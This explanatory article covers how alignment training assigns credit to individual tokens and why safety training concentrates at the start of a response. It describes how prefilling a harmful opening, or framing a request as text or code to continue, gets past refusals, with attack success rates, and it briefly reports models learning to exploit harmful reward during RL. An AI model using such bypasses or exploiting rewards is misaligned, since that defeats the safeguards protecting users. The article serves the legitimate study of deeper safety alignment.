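# Where in a response alignment training acts

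## How one judgment of a response becomes a training signal for each token

A chat assistant is trained in two stages. In the first, a language model learns to predict text from a very large corpus. The resulting base model will continue any text but has no particular tendency to answer questions or refuse requests. In the second stage, alignment training, developers train the base model to follow instructions, answer in ways people prefer and refuse harmful requests, which produces an aligned model.

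Most alignment training uses a judgment of the whole response. A human rater, or a model standing in for one, picks the better of two finished answers, or a program checks whether a math solution ends in the right number. But the model produces an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and training can change its answers only by changing the probabilities of individual tokens. Training therefore has to turn one judgment into hundreds of small adjustments, and how it does this affects which parts of a response it acts on.

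### One token at a time

At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and whatever the response contains so far. The software draws one token from that distribution, appends it, and runs the model again. As Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs*, describe it, the loop stops when the model produces an end marker or hits a length limit. A token's place in the response is its position, and the text before it is its prefix. The probability of the whole response is the product of the next-token probabilities:

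$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $y_t$ the token at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ its prefix, and $\pi_\theta$ the model with parameters $\theta$.

Suppose a user asks for something harmful and the model answers "I cannot help", which is four tokens including the end marker. If their probabilities are 0.9, 0.5, 0.95 and 0.9, the probability of the whole response is their product, about 0.38. Training uses the logarithm of this product, which is a sum with one term per token, so a judgment of the whole response can act on each token through its term.

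Each of those probabilities holds only for its own prefix. If the text reads "I can help" instead of "I cannot help", the end marker is no longer the likely next token, because instructions usually follow. The loop never revises an earlier token. The model computes the next token in the same way whoever wrote the prefix, so anyone who runs a model on their own machine can write the first words of its response and let it continue from there. Text that someone other than the model puts into the response is called a prefill.

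### What four training methods give each token

The common training methods all move the parameters along a sum of this form:

$$\sum_{t} c_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The gradient is the direction that makes token $t$ more likely after its prefix. The multiplier $c_t$ sets the size of the step in that direction, and a negative value makes the token less likely. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, call this multiplier the token's credit. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) calls it the gradient coefficient and derives it for each of the methods below.

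**Supervised fine-tuning** takes a prompt together with a response that somebody has already written or selected, and minimizes

$$-\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

The credit is 1 at every token. The word that decides the answer and the full stop at the end count alike.

**Reinforcement learning from human feedback** (RLHF) replaces the written example with a score. People compare pairs of responses, a second network called the reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then generates responses of its own and trains on the scores. The standard algorithm for that last step is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which maximizes

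$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big), \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

The advantage $A_t$ measures how much better the outcome was than expected, as judged at token $t$. The ratio $\rho_t$ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model sampled the response, so it starts at 1. Clipping removes a token's gradient once $\rho_t$ has moved more than $\varepsilon$, commonly 0.2, from 1 in the wanted direction. Until then, each token's credit is essentially its own $A_t$.

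**Direct preference optimization** (DPO) does without both the reward model and the sampling during training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a fixed set of comparisons is enough, with the loss

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s(y_w) - s(y_l)\,]\big), \qquad s(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

Here $s(y)$ is the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of a response, $y_w$ is the preferred response, $y_l$ is the other one, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model, $\beta$ is a constant and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to one between 0 and 1. Each token gets a credit of $+\beta w$ in the preferred response and $-\beta w$ in the other, with the same weight $w$ for every token in the pair. This weight is one half at the first update, rises toward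 1 if the model ranks the pair wrongly, and falls toward 0 once the model ranks it rightly by a wide margin. If both responses open with the same words, the two pushes on those words cancel exactly, so the signal begins at the first token where the responses differ.

**Group-relative policy optimization** (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced, goes back to sampling. It draws a group of responses to the same prompt, scores each, and gives every token of response $i$ the advantage

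$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}.$$

This advantage then goes into PPO's clipped expression. If all responses in the group earn the same reward, the advantage's numerator is zero and the reward has no effect on the update. This happens often. Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026), in *VeriGate*, found that 41.7% of the prompts in a standard math set were zero-reward prompts for a 7-billion-parameter model before GRPO training, and 39.3% still were after one pass through the data. The reward also has no effect when every response succeeds, so a request that the model already refuses in every sample adds nothing to its training to refuse.

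### A four-token example

Take "I cannot help" again, and let a judge give the finished response a reward of 1 because it is a refusal. The baseline, meaning the model's average reward on this prompt, is 0.5. With nothing else to go on, the advantage is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and it is 0.5 at all four positions. Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, prove this in general: if the only reward comes at the end, every token gets that reward minus the baseline. (GRPO also divides by the standard deviation. With half the group at 1 and half at 0 that is 0.5 too, so each advantage becomes 1, still equal across tokens.)

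The four advantages would be the same whichever token was responsible for the reward. Intuitively, it was "cannot", because "I" could just as well have opened a compliant answer and "help" followed almost automatically. But if the judge had been rewarding brevity, the end marker would have been responsible.

PPO can give tokens different training signals because it trains a second network, the value function, to predict the final reward from any prefix. The values below are invented but consistent with the description so far. A response that begins "I cannot" may still comply, so its value is 0.95 rather than 1.

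| Token | Value before | Value after | Advantage, single baseline | Advantage, one-step change in value | Advantage, λ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.47 |
| cannot | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| help | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| end marker | 0.95 | 1 (the reward) | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The one-step column credits each token with the change in expected reward it caused, and nearly all of the credit lands on "cannot". People usually run PPO with generalized advantage estimation, which assigns credit less precisely. It credits a token with its own change in value plus every later change, shrunk by a factor λ for each position in between. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), a close reproduction of an early summarization system, sets λ to 0.95, and at that setting "I" regains almost all the credit it had lost. The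 value function mostly removes credit from tokens *after* the decisive one. Earlier tokens lose credit only with distance. About 8% of the credit for the change at "cannot" would go to a token fifty positions earlier.

Uniform credit still trains the model correctly on average. Over many samples, "I" opens refusals and compliant answers equally often, so its +0.5s and −0.5s cancel. Responses that begin "I cannot" earn the reward 95% of the time, so "cannot" averages 0.45, the same as in the one-step column. Mishra and colleagues explain that, in general, subtracting a baseline that does not depend on the sampled token leaves the expected gradient unchanged.

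Applying one judgment to every token makes each token's update noisy. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) splits a token's update into its own contribution and the summed contributions of all the other tokens, and argues that in a long response the second part can vary far more than the first. The split assumes that contributions add up, which may not hold for real rewards, but the point about variance seems right. A value function can reduce this noise, but it requires a second large network, whose errors affect the advantages. *DeepSeekMath* dropped the value function partly because it may be hard to train one to be accurate at every token when only the last token is scored. Other methods reward individual sentences or steps, though Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) warn in *S2T-RLHF* that very fine-grained credit can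 amplify errors in the reward.

### The KL penalty

RLHF does not maximize the reward alone. Its objective, as Rafailov and colleagues write it, is the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence between the model in training and the reference model. For two next-token distributions $p$ and $q$ the KL divergence is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_{v} p(v) \log \frac{p(v)}{q(v)},$$

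where the sum runs over the vocabulary. It is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as $p$ puts weight on tokens that $q$ made unlikely. The penalty keeps the model near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate. It also keeps responses varied, where pure reward maximization might settle on a single high-scoring answer.

PPO applies the KL penalty to each token separately. Suppose the reference model gave "cannot" a probability of 0.25 and the current model gives it 0.5. The log of the ratio is 0.69, so with $\beta$ at 0.05, the setting in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), the token loses about 0.035 of reward. The KL penalty is the only part of the RLHF reward that starts out with a separate value for each token. In a sample response from *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, the end marker has a score of 4.50 and every other token has only a KL amount.

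GRPO puts the penalty into the loss instead, so a token's credit becomes $A_i + \beta(\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta - 1)$. With *DeepSeekMath*'s $\beta$ of 0.04, "cannot" would lose 0.02. GRPO's credits therefore vary slightly between tokens, but the differences come from the reference model and don't show which token earned the reward. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), many developers of reasoning models now switch the penalty off.

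### Whose prefixes the model trains on

Each term in the credit sum concerns a token *after a particular prefix*, so the source of the training text matters. Supervised fine-tuning and standard DPO use fixed text. PPO and GRPO are on-policy, or close to it, because they train on responses the current model has just produced.

A model trained on fixed text learns to predict each token from a prefix it did not write, but in use it has to continue its own text. An odd choice early in the response can produce a prefix that the training text never covered, and every later prediction depends on it. *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes* (2026) calls this mismatch exposure bias, the usual term, and *When Teacher Guidance Misleads* (2026) notes that it can accumulate along the response. One remedy is on-policy distillation, in which the model writes the response and a teacher model supplies the target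 at each token. The developers of Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 have used it.

*DeepSeekMath* provides a fairly clean test of how much on-policy text helps. It compares two ways of fine-tuning a model on sampled solutions that reached the right answer. One samples from the frozen starting model, and the other samples from the current model as it trains. They performed about equally early on, when the current model was still nearly identical to the starting one, but the on-policy method did clearly better later.

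On-policy training also tends to change a model less. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on math, science questions and tool use, once with supervised fine-tuning and once with GRPO without a KL penalty. At equal skill on the new task, the GRPO models had drifted less in KL divergence and kept more of their old abilities. I don't think this advantage is specific to reinforcement learning, because in a small image task they also fine-tuned a model on labels chosen to minimize the divergence, and it forgot even less. *Multi-Turn On-Policy Distillation with Prefix Replay* (2026) cites evidence that whether on-policy text is the better choice depends on the stage of alignment.

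On-policy training also has a gap, because it covers only the prefixes that the model tends to write. A model that almost never opens its reply to a harmful request with "Sure" gets almost no training on what should come after "Sure", even though a prefill can make its reply start that way.

### Reward, gradient and changed behavior

In the same training run, the reward can land on one token, the gradient can be large at others, and the model's behavior can change at others still. Placing the reward on the last token therefore does not by itself show that training acts there.

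Which tokens receive the reward is a design decision. In RLHF, as *Back to Basics* (2024) describes it, only the end marker receives the reward model's score, because the response is complete only at that point.

The size of the gradient depends on both the advantage and how likely the token already was. Raising a token's logit (its raw score before the model converts scores into probabilities) raises its log-probability at a rate of one minus its probability. The push on the logit is this rate times the advantage. If the advantage is 0.5 for every token, the pushes on the four tokens of "I cannot help" are 0.05, 0.25, 0.025 and 0.05. "Cannot" gets ten times the push of "help" because the model gave it a probability of 0.5, compared with 0.95 for "help".

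Yang and colleagues measured this during GRPO training on logic puzzles and found gradients roughly proportional to one minus the token's probability. When they updated the model only on tokens with a probability below 0.25, the probabilities of tokens above 0.75 shifted more than when they trained on those tokens directly. All tokens share the same parameters, so an update at one position also changes the predictions at others.

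*What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) finds that unlikely tokens dominate only while training stays close to on-policy. If developers reuse each batch for many updates, the ratios of unlikely tokens vary widely, clipping removes those tokens from the update, and likely tokens come to dominate.

Finding where training changed a model's behavior requires comparing its predictions before and after. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), from a team at Alibaba, uses a symmetric variant of the KL divergence to make this comparison for two versions of a 32-billion-parameter model trained on math with GRPO-style methods. More than 83% of positions show almost no change in one version, and more than 98% in the other, even though training gave every token in a response the same advantage. The average change is largest near the start of the response and rises slightly again at the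 end. Supervised fine-tuning of the same base model changed far more positions, all along the response, but those changes were also larger near the start. These models were trained to solve math problems, and the pattern could be quite different in a model trained to refuse.

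## Measuring which tokens training has changed

To see what training did to a model's predictions, researchers take one finished response and run both the base model and the aligned model over it. Neither model writes anything. At each position the two models receive the same prompt and the same prefix, and each returns a probability for every possible next token. The KL divergence between the two distributions measures the change at that position:

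$$D_t = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

Averaging $D_t$ over many responses gives a curve from the first token to the last.

Suppose that, for a harmful request, the aligned model gives "I" a probability of 0.96 as the first token and the base model gives it 0.20. If we treat all other tokens as one, $D_1$ is 0.96 ln(0.96/0.20) + 0.04 ln(0.04/0.80), or about 1.39. After "I cannot help", the two models may give every possible next token the same probability, which makes the divergence zero. Their probabilities could still differ sharply after some other prefix, so the curve depends on which response the researchers chose to score.

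### Refusals and the first few tokens

The idea of shallow safety alignment comes from Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They used a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5-Turbo to collect harmful answers to 330 harmful requests from the HEx-PHI benchmark. Then they compared how the base and aligned versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B predicted each token of those answers. In both families, the predictions diverged far more at the first few tokens than at later ones. Once a harmful answer is under way, the aligned model predicts the next token much as the base model does.

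The aligned models almost never write such answers themselves. On the same benchmark, Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and the aligned Gemma began 96.7% with "I am unable". Qi and colleagues therefore ran a second test, in which they prefilled the base models' replies with a refusal opening, let the models continue, and had GPT-4 judge whether the results were harmful.

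| Opening placed in the response | Harmful answers, base Llama-2-7B | Harmful answers, base Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Without any prefill, the aligned versions gave harmful answers to 0% and 2.1% of the requests. A five-word prefill therefore made base Gemma about as safe on this benchmark as the aligned version.

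The base models had presumably learned from ordinary text that people who begin by declining don't usually go on to comply, so safety training could produce refusals by changing only the opening. The prefix test doesn't show that it did, since a model might learn to refuse in a more thorough way and still open with "I cannot". We also need the divergence curve to show that training changed only the opening, and together the two results are much stronger evidence than either alone.

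Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, looked at the same readiness to continue in the probabilities themselves. They used 256 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer, and recorded how likely the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B found each actual next token. The average probability climbed steeply after the first few positions and then levelled off. It did so for the harmful answers as well as for the refusals, which means that a base model will carry on with whichever one it finds in front of it. (Lyu and colleagues also use this to explain why training gathers at the start.)

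The curve has a similar shape when fine-tuning undoes alignment. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers and compared the result with the original chat model. Within a few gradient steps, the probabilities of the first tokens had shifted much more than those of later ones.

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, repeated the measurement on Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model than Llama-2. Using HEx-PHI requests, they found a divergence of about 1.8 at the early positions and about 0.5 at the late ones. The divergence again falls later in the response, but 0.5 is not negligible. With only two possible tokens, raising the probability of one from 0.50 to 0.95 would give a divergence of about that size. In this model, the change seems to be concentrated at the start of the response but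 not confined to it.

*Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a related measurement. It compares Qwen3-0.6B, a small reasoning model, with a copy of the same model that had a safety instruction in its prompt. The divergence between the two, measured on the plain model's own responses to 500 harmful examples, spiked within the first 10 tokens and decayed after position 30. The comparison doesn't include a base model, so it locates the tokens where a safety instruction would change the model's predictions, and those are also early.

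All of these are small models with open weights. The method needs the next-token probabilities of both versions, and the companies behind the strongest models don't publish their base versions, so it is not known whether the curve looks the same for those models.

### The same slope on harmless requests

An early peak also appears on harmless requests, so it is weaker evidence about safety than if it appeared only on harmful ones. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) had found one a year earlier on 1,000 mostly ordinary instructions.

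Their main measure was simpler than KL divergence. They had an aligned model write its response, always taking its most likely token, and then checked how the base model ranked each token. On average, the base model ranked 77.7% of them first and 92.2% in its top three. The tokens whose rank had changed were mostly stylistic, such as "Thank" at the start of a reply, "However", and "Remember" before a closing reminder, but they also included words of refusal such as "cannot" and "sorry". The KL divergence fell over the course of the response, and toward the end the base model often gave the aligned model's choice a probability near 1.

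Lin and colleagues took this as support for the view that alignment mostly teaches a speaking style, and they showed that a base model with three well-chosen examples in its prompt could match some aligned models. But a chat model has to learn to open like an assistant whatever the user asks, and this alone produces divergence at the first tokens, so it could explain some of the peak that Qi and colleagues found on harmful requests.

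Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tested how deep in the network these early changes go. They froze all of base Llama-2 except its output layer, the last step that turns the model's internal state into token scores, and trained that layer to imitate the chat model. Training this layer alone brought the divergence over roughly the first 10 tokens close to zero, but a gap remained later in the response.

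How much the output layer could learn differed greatly by task. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the share of harmful answers on a safety benchmark fell from 66% to 0, matching the full chat model. So on that benchmark, the base model's internal state already held what a refusal requires, and training only had to connect it to different words. On grade-school math, accuracy rose from 3.7% to 14.0%, compared with 23.0% for the chat model.

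### Where preference data carry their signal

If the model changes most at the start of the response, the reason might be that preferred and rejected answers in the training data differ there. Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025; a different Qi) tested this in *Shallow Preference Signals*. They kept only the first part of both responses in each pair from standard preference datasets, then trained reward models on the shortened pairs. They evaluated the models on RewardBench, a collection of response pairs in which a reward model should score the better response higher.

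| Training data | Full responses | First 50% | First 40% | First 33% | First 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 75.9% | 75.9% | 76.4% | 70.0% | 69.9% |
| UltraFeedback | 73.9% | 73.3% | 71.9% | 70.2% | 63.6% |
| RLHFlow | 66.0% | 72.2% | 69.7% | 62.4% | 55.6% |
| SHP (written by people) | 70.1% | 70.6% | 69.9% | 68.8% | 67.1% |

The reward models did about as well when given 40 to 50% of each response as when given all of it, and on one dataset they did clearly better. DPO gave a similar result. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct started with a length-adjusted win rate of 21.5% against a standard opponent. DPO raised this to 24.9% with either the full Skywork responses or their first 40%, and to 25.2% with their first halves. With 25% of the text, DPO no longer raised the win rate.

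The pattern also held in the SHP row, where people wrote the responses and supplied the preferences, which suggests that it isn't peculiar to machine-written text. Language models wrote the responses in the other datasets, and a model that starts a response badly tends to continue it badly, so the early signal in those datasets could be a by-product of how models write.

Some category scores changed much more than the totals. On Skywork, truncating responses to 40% lowered the reward model's score on ordinary chat from 80.7% to 70.4% and raised its score on reasoning from 70.4% to 81.0%. The gain on RLHFlow also came almost entirely from reasoning, while chat and safety both got slightly worse. Truncation seems to have removed something misleading from the reasoning examples and something useful from the chat examples, so it might well make a reward model for a chat assistant worse.

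Forty percent of a 400-token answer is 160 tokens, whereas the safety results concern perhaps the first ten. The experiment also always kept the beginning of the response, so it can't distinguish a signal that is concentrated at the start from one that repeats throughout. If a better answer is better in every paragraph, the second half alone might work just as well.

Comparing a DPO-trained version of Llama-3-8B with the fine-tuned model it started from gives more direct evidence, because it separates the effect of preference training from the general switch from raw text to chat. On 1,000 ordinary instructions, the divergence between the two models was again high at the first tokens and then fell. Qi and colleagues also had the DPO model write the first tokens of a response and the earlier model write the rest. For a given total divergence, this produced higher reward than blending the two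 models at every token.

### Training for mathematical reasoning

Reinforcement learning on math problems also leaves most positions unchanged, but the ones it changes are spread through the response. In *Sparse but Critical*, the model trained with DAPO, a GRPO variant with looser clipping and no KL penalty, had more changed positions than the one trained with the more tightly constrained SimpleRL. The average change peaked near the start, but in individual responses strongly changed positions appeared at irregular intervals throughout.

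The average also uses a different scale, because the Alibaba team divided each token's position by the length of the response. These solutions often run to a thousand tokens or more, so "near the start" can mean the first hundred tokens, which is enough for an entire refusal.

The changed tokens fall into less clear categories than in the chat models. Function words, reasoning terms and pieces of equations were common among the strongly changed tokens, and numerals and operators were common among the unchanged ones. Yet most occurrences of "the", one of the most frequent changed tokens, had hardly changed. Whether a token changed depends little on the word itself and mainly on whether the solution could go more than one way at that point.

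A token-swapping experiment tested whether the changed positions caused the improvement. The base model wrote each solution, but the trained model chose the token wherever the two models' distributions differed by more than a threshold. On the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition, base Qwen2.5-32B solved 8% and its SimpleRL version about 25%. Letting the trained model replace an average of 38 tokens per response, under 4% of the text, closed the gap. When the trained model wrote the solutions and the base model chose the tokens at the divergent positions, 29 replacements brought accuracy back down to 8%.

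DAPO had improved the model more, to about 45%, and the improvement depended on more tokens, with 280 needed to reproduce it and 173 to undo it. On the 2025 problems, 13 tokens from the SimpleRL model raised the base model's score to more than 14%, slightly above the SimpleRL model's.

Most of the tokens that the base model substituted were sensible, and a human reader would often have seen no difference, but the solutions still went wrong. Accuracy rose or fell gradually with the number of swaps, so no single token was decisive. At strongly changed positions, the trained model's first choice was usually already among the base model's top three (over 80% of cases for DAPO and over 90% for SimpleRL), so training had mostly changed which of several plausible continuations the model picked.

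The refusal-prefix test is in effect a token swap of the same kind, in which the researchers supply the tokens. A few words at the start of a response recover nearly all of an aligned model's measured safety, while recovering a math model's skill takes dozens or hundreds of tokens spread through the response.

Position is therefore a reasonable guide to what safety training changed, but a poor one for other training. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026), which corrects a base model at selected tokens during generation, is consistent with this. Selecting tokens by position may work for safety, but selecting those where the model is most uncertain about the next token generalized better to other goals.

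### What the divergence leaves out

KL divergence measures how far apart two predictions are, regardless of what they differ about. In *EOPSA* (2026), which trains a model to imitate a safer teacher, safety-related tokens made up 29.0% of the positions where the two diverged and 48.3% of the total divergence. The rest was function words and other stylistic tokens. In the Qwen3 measurement, "Sure" and "Here" had large divergences, as one would hope, but so did the word "Title" and the asterisks that mark bold text. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compared Qwen2.5-1.5B with its instruction-tuned version and found a larger divergence on benign prompts (23.4) than on adversarial ones (18.9).

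Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, proves under certain assumptions that the divergence at each position tracks how much that token determines whether the response is harmful. But in Young's setup, training rewards only reductions in harm. Real alignment training also rewards tone, formatting and helpfulness, all of which contribute to the measured divergence.

A better comparison would use a second model that has learned the same format without the safety behavior. *ShallowDefend* (2026) has something close to this. Its method trains a model to write an assessment of the conversation and an explicit decision before it answers. Both the aligned model and an unaligned counterpart differed sharply from the base model from the first token onward, because the base model starts answering at once. Comparing the aligned model only with the base model could easily have led someone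 to conclude that safety training had acted on the first token. The two trained models differed from each other throughout the assessment, most of all around the decision, and hardly at all afterwards.

Small divergences can mislead too. Suppose training lowers the probability that a reply to a harmful request opens with "Sure" from 1% to 0.1%. With all other tokens treated as one, the divergence is about 0.007, which would be too small to see on any of these curves. Yet over 10,000 such requests, about 10 replies would open with "Sure" instead of 100. Lin and colleagues' ranking would miss the change, since "Sure" wasn't the top choice before or after training.

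Averaging over responses hides another kind of small change, in the rare token that determines whether the answer is right, because that token falls at a different position in each response. Chen and colleagues give an example from a problem about the price of pastries. The chat model added $204, $160 and $330 and correctly wrote $694. The base model with only its output layer retrained set out the same steps in the same style but wrote $894, getting one digit wrong near the end of the response.

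The studies also differ in which text they score. Lin and colleagues scored the aligned model's own responses, the Alibaba team scored the math-trained model's responses, and Qi and colleagues scored harmful answers that neither of their models had written. On harmful requests, this choice can reverse the meaning of a low divergence. If the text is a refusal, a low divergence at token 50 means that the base model would also have continued the refusal, which is harmless and, given the prefix test, unsurprising. If the text is a harmful answer, the same low divergence means that the aligned model predicts the next harmful word about as readily as a model with no safety training.

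Only harmful text can therefore show how deep safety training goes. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat further on examples in which a harmful answer breaks off and turns into a refusal, and the divergence at later tokens of harmful text rose well above its earlier level. The low values they had first measured there were a result of how the developers had trained the model.

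## Why safety training gathers at the start of a response

On harmful text, an ordinary aligned model predicts the later tokens almost the same way its base model does. Researchers have offered four explanations. Qi and colleagues attribute this to the training data, which rarely show a refusal after a harmful beginning. Young attributes it to the training objective, which gives tokens no gradient once earlier tokens have determined whether the response is harmful. Lyu and colleagues argue that the later words of a refusal are already so predictable that training on them changes the model little. Bach and colleagues argue that the training signal weakens over the course of the response.

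The explanations lead to different remedies. Developers can add the missing examples if the problem is the data, but more training on the same objective won't help if the problem is the objective itself.

### No examples of turning back

When people write answers for supervised fine-tuning, they don't naturally start to explain how to build a bomb and then stop to refuse. RLHF doesn't supply such examples either, because a model that has learned to open with a refusal hardly ever samples a harmful opening.

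Qi and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case. Suppose training lowers the probability of a harmful answer's first token to 0 but leaves the probability of the rest of the answer, given that token, at 1. The probability of the whole answer is then 0, so training on the model's own responses has nothing left to correct, but anyone who prefills that token still gets the rest of the answer.

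*Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* (2024) calls the gap in the data a refusal position bias and counts where refusals occur. Across 800 queries from six kinds of attack, Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused 480 times, and 478 of those refusals came within the first five tokens. The 70-billion-parameter version refused 443 times, 441 of them within the first five tokens. These counts fit the explanation, but they would probably look the same if one of the other three explanations were right.

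Changing the training data is a better test. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on harmful answers that turn into refusals up to 100 tokens into the response. They used the usual supervised loss and only 256 such examples, mixed with ordinary instructions. As the previous section described, this raised the divergence at later tokens of harmful text. Gradient descent can therefore change the model's behavior as far as token 100, so something else must have kept safety training near the start.

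*Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* ran a similar test on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model, placing a random-length piece of a harmful answer before each refusal in the training data. The success rate of an attack that drops the chat formatting and presents the request as a text to continue fell from 95% to 25%. An attack that hides the request in a code-completion task succeeded about as often as before (86% before, 88% after). Only training the model to say "sorry" after *every* prefix of the harmful answer reduced the code attack's success rate, to 28%. The lack of examples of refusing partway through a harmful answer therefore explains a good deal of the weakness, but adding a few doesn't fix all of it.

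The same team also tried DPO on these pairs of safe and harmful answers, and it helped against most of the attacks but not the code attack. DPO does train on harmful text and lowers its probability, but it makes a refusal more likely only from the first token. The training data still contains no example of a refusal that follows a harmful beginning.

Developers' data may have improved since 2024. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on the language model Beam, describes safety data that includes conversations whose earlier turns already contain violating content. The model learns from these to recover and refuse further requests. However, it recovers at the start of a new turn, and examples of this are easier to write naturally than examples of recovering in the middle of a sentence.

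Some evidence also supports the on-policy half of the argument, though in a case where the effect helps safety. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) used GRPO to train models in environments where harmful behavior could earn reward. In one environment, two base models learned to exploit this heavily, while some chat models of the same size hardly did. The paper's explanation is that on-policy training can reinforce only what a model already produces, and a safety-trained model seldom produces the harmful behavior. For the same reason, such a model would not learn to recover once it had begun to behave harmfully.

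### The gradient where harm is still undecided

Young starts from a function $\mathrm{Harm}(y)$ that gives every complete response a score between 0 and 1. The central quantity is the expected harm given the prefix,

$$h_t = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Harm}(y) \mid y_1, \dots, y_t\big],$$

where the average runs over all the ways in which the current model might finish the response. Before the first token, $h_0$ is the average harm for this prompt. After the last, $h_T$ is the score itself. (It is the value function of PPO, with harm in place of reward.)

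Averaged over the possible next tokens, $h_t$ equals $h_{t-1}$, because the earlier forecast already took all continuations into account. A sequence with this property is called a martingale. The actual next token usually moves the forecast up or down by some amount $\Delta_t = h_t - h_{t-1}$, and the final score is the starting forecast plus all of these changes:

$$\mathrm{Harm}(y) = h_0 + \sum_t \Delta_t.$$

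The gradient of expected harm follows from the standard policy-gradient identity

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Harm}(y)] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathrm{Harm}(y) \sum_t s_t\Big], \qquad s_t = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Here $s_t$ is the score function, the direction that makes token $t$ more likely. Its average over the model's own next-token distribution is zero. Substituting the sum for $\mathrm{Harm}(y)$ gives a product of some $\Delta_i$ with some $s_t$ for every pair of positions, and most of these products vanish on average. If the change in forecast came before token $t$, it is a constant by the time the model chooses that token, and $s_t$ averages to zero. If it comes after token $t$, the change itself averages to zero. Only the products with $i = t$ survive, and so

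$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Harm}(y)] = \sum_t \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}}\Big[\mathrm{Cov}\big(h_t,\, s_t \mid y_{<t}\big)\Big].$$

The contribution of position $t$ is the covariance between expected harm and the score function. If every plausible next token leaves expected harm unchanged, the covariance is zero and training at that position does not favor one token over another. The same identity applies outside language and safety. *When to Stop Penalizing Actions?* (2026) derives it for robots, with the chance of completing a task in place of harm.

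Young defines the harm horizon as the smallest $k$ such that the first $k$ tokens determine the harm score. Beyond this horizon, $h_t$ no longer depends on the next token, so the gradient is exactly zero. Young concludes that when harm has a short horizon, shallow alignment is the best solution to the standard objectives, and neither better optimization nor more data would make the alignment deeper.

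The exact theorem applies only when the first $k$ tokens fix the score with certainty. A softmax gives every token a nonzero probability, so any continuation is possible, and the condition holds only if the scorer ignores everything after those $k$ tokens. A judge who reads the whole response takes the later tokens into account, since "Sure, here is how" followed by a refusal is not a harmful answer.

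A weaker result still holds, in which the gradient at a position is small when harm is *nearly* settled. Young defines the harm information at position $t$ as $I_t = \mathbb{E}[\Delta_t^2]$ and shows that the squared size of the gradient there is at most a constant times $I_t$. For a yes-or-no outcome, *When to Stop Penalizing Actions?* gives the total information left after a prefix as $P(1-P)$, where $P$ is the chance of success. The same formula holds when $P is the chance of harm. If the model would turn a prefix into a harmful answer half the time, the information left is 0.25, and if it would do so 95% of the time, the information left is 0.0475.

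But in this softer version, the horizon depends on the model as well as the text. After "Sure, here is how", it is nearly settled whether the response will be harmful, because the current model seldom switches to a refusal from there. If a model often did, later tokens would still carry plenty of information about harm, and so would provide a gradient to learn from.

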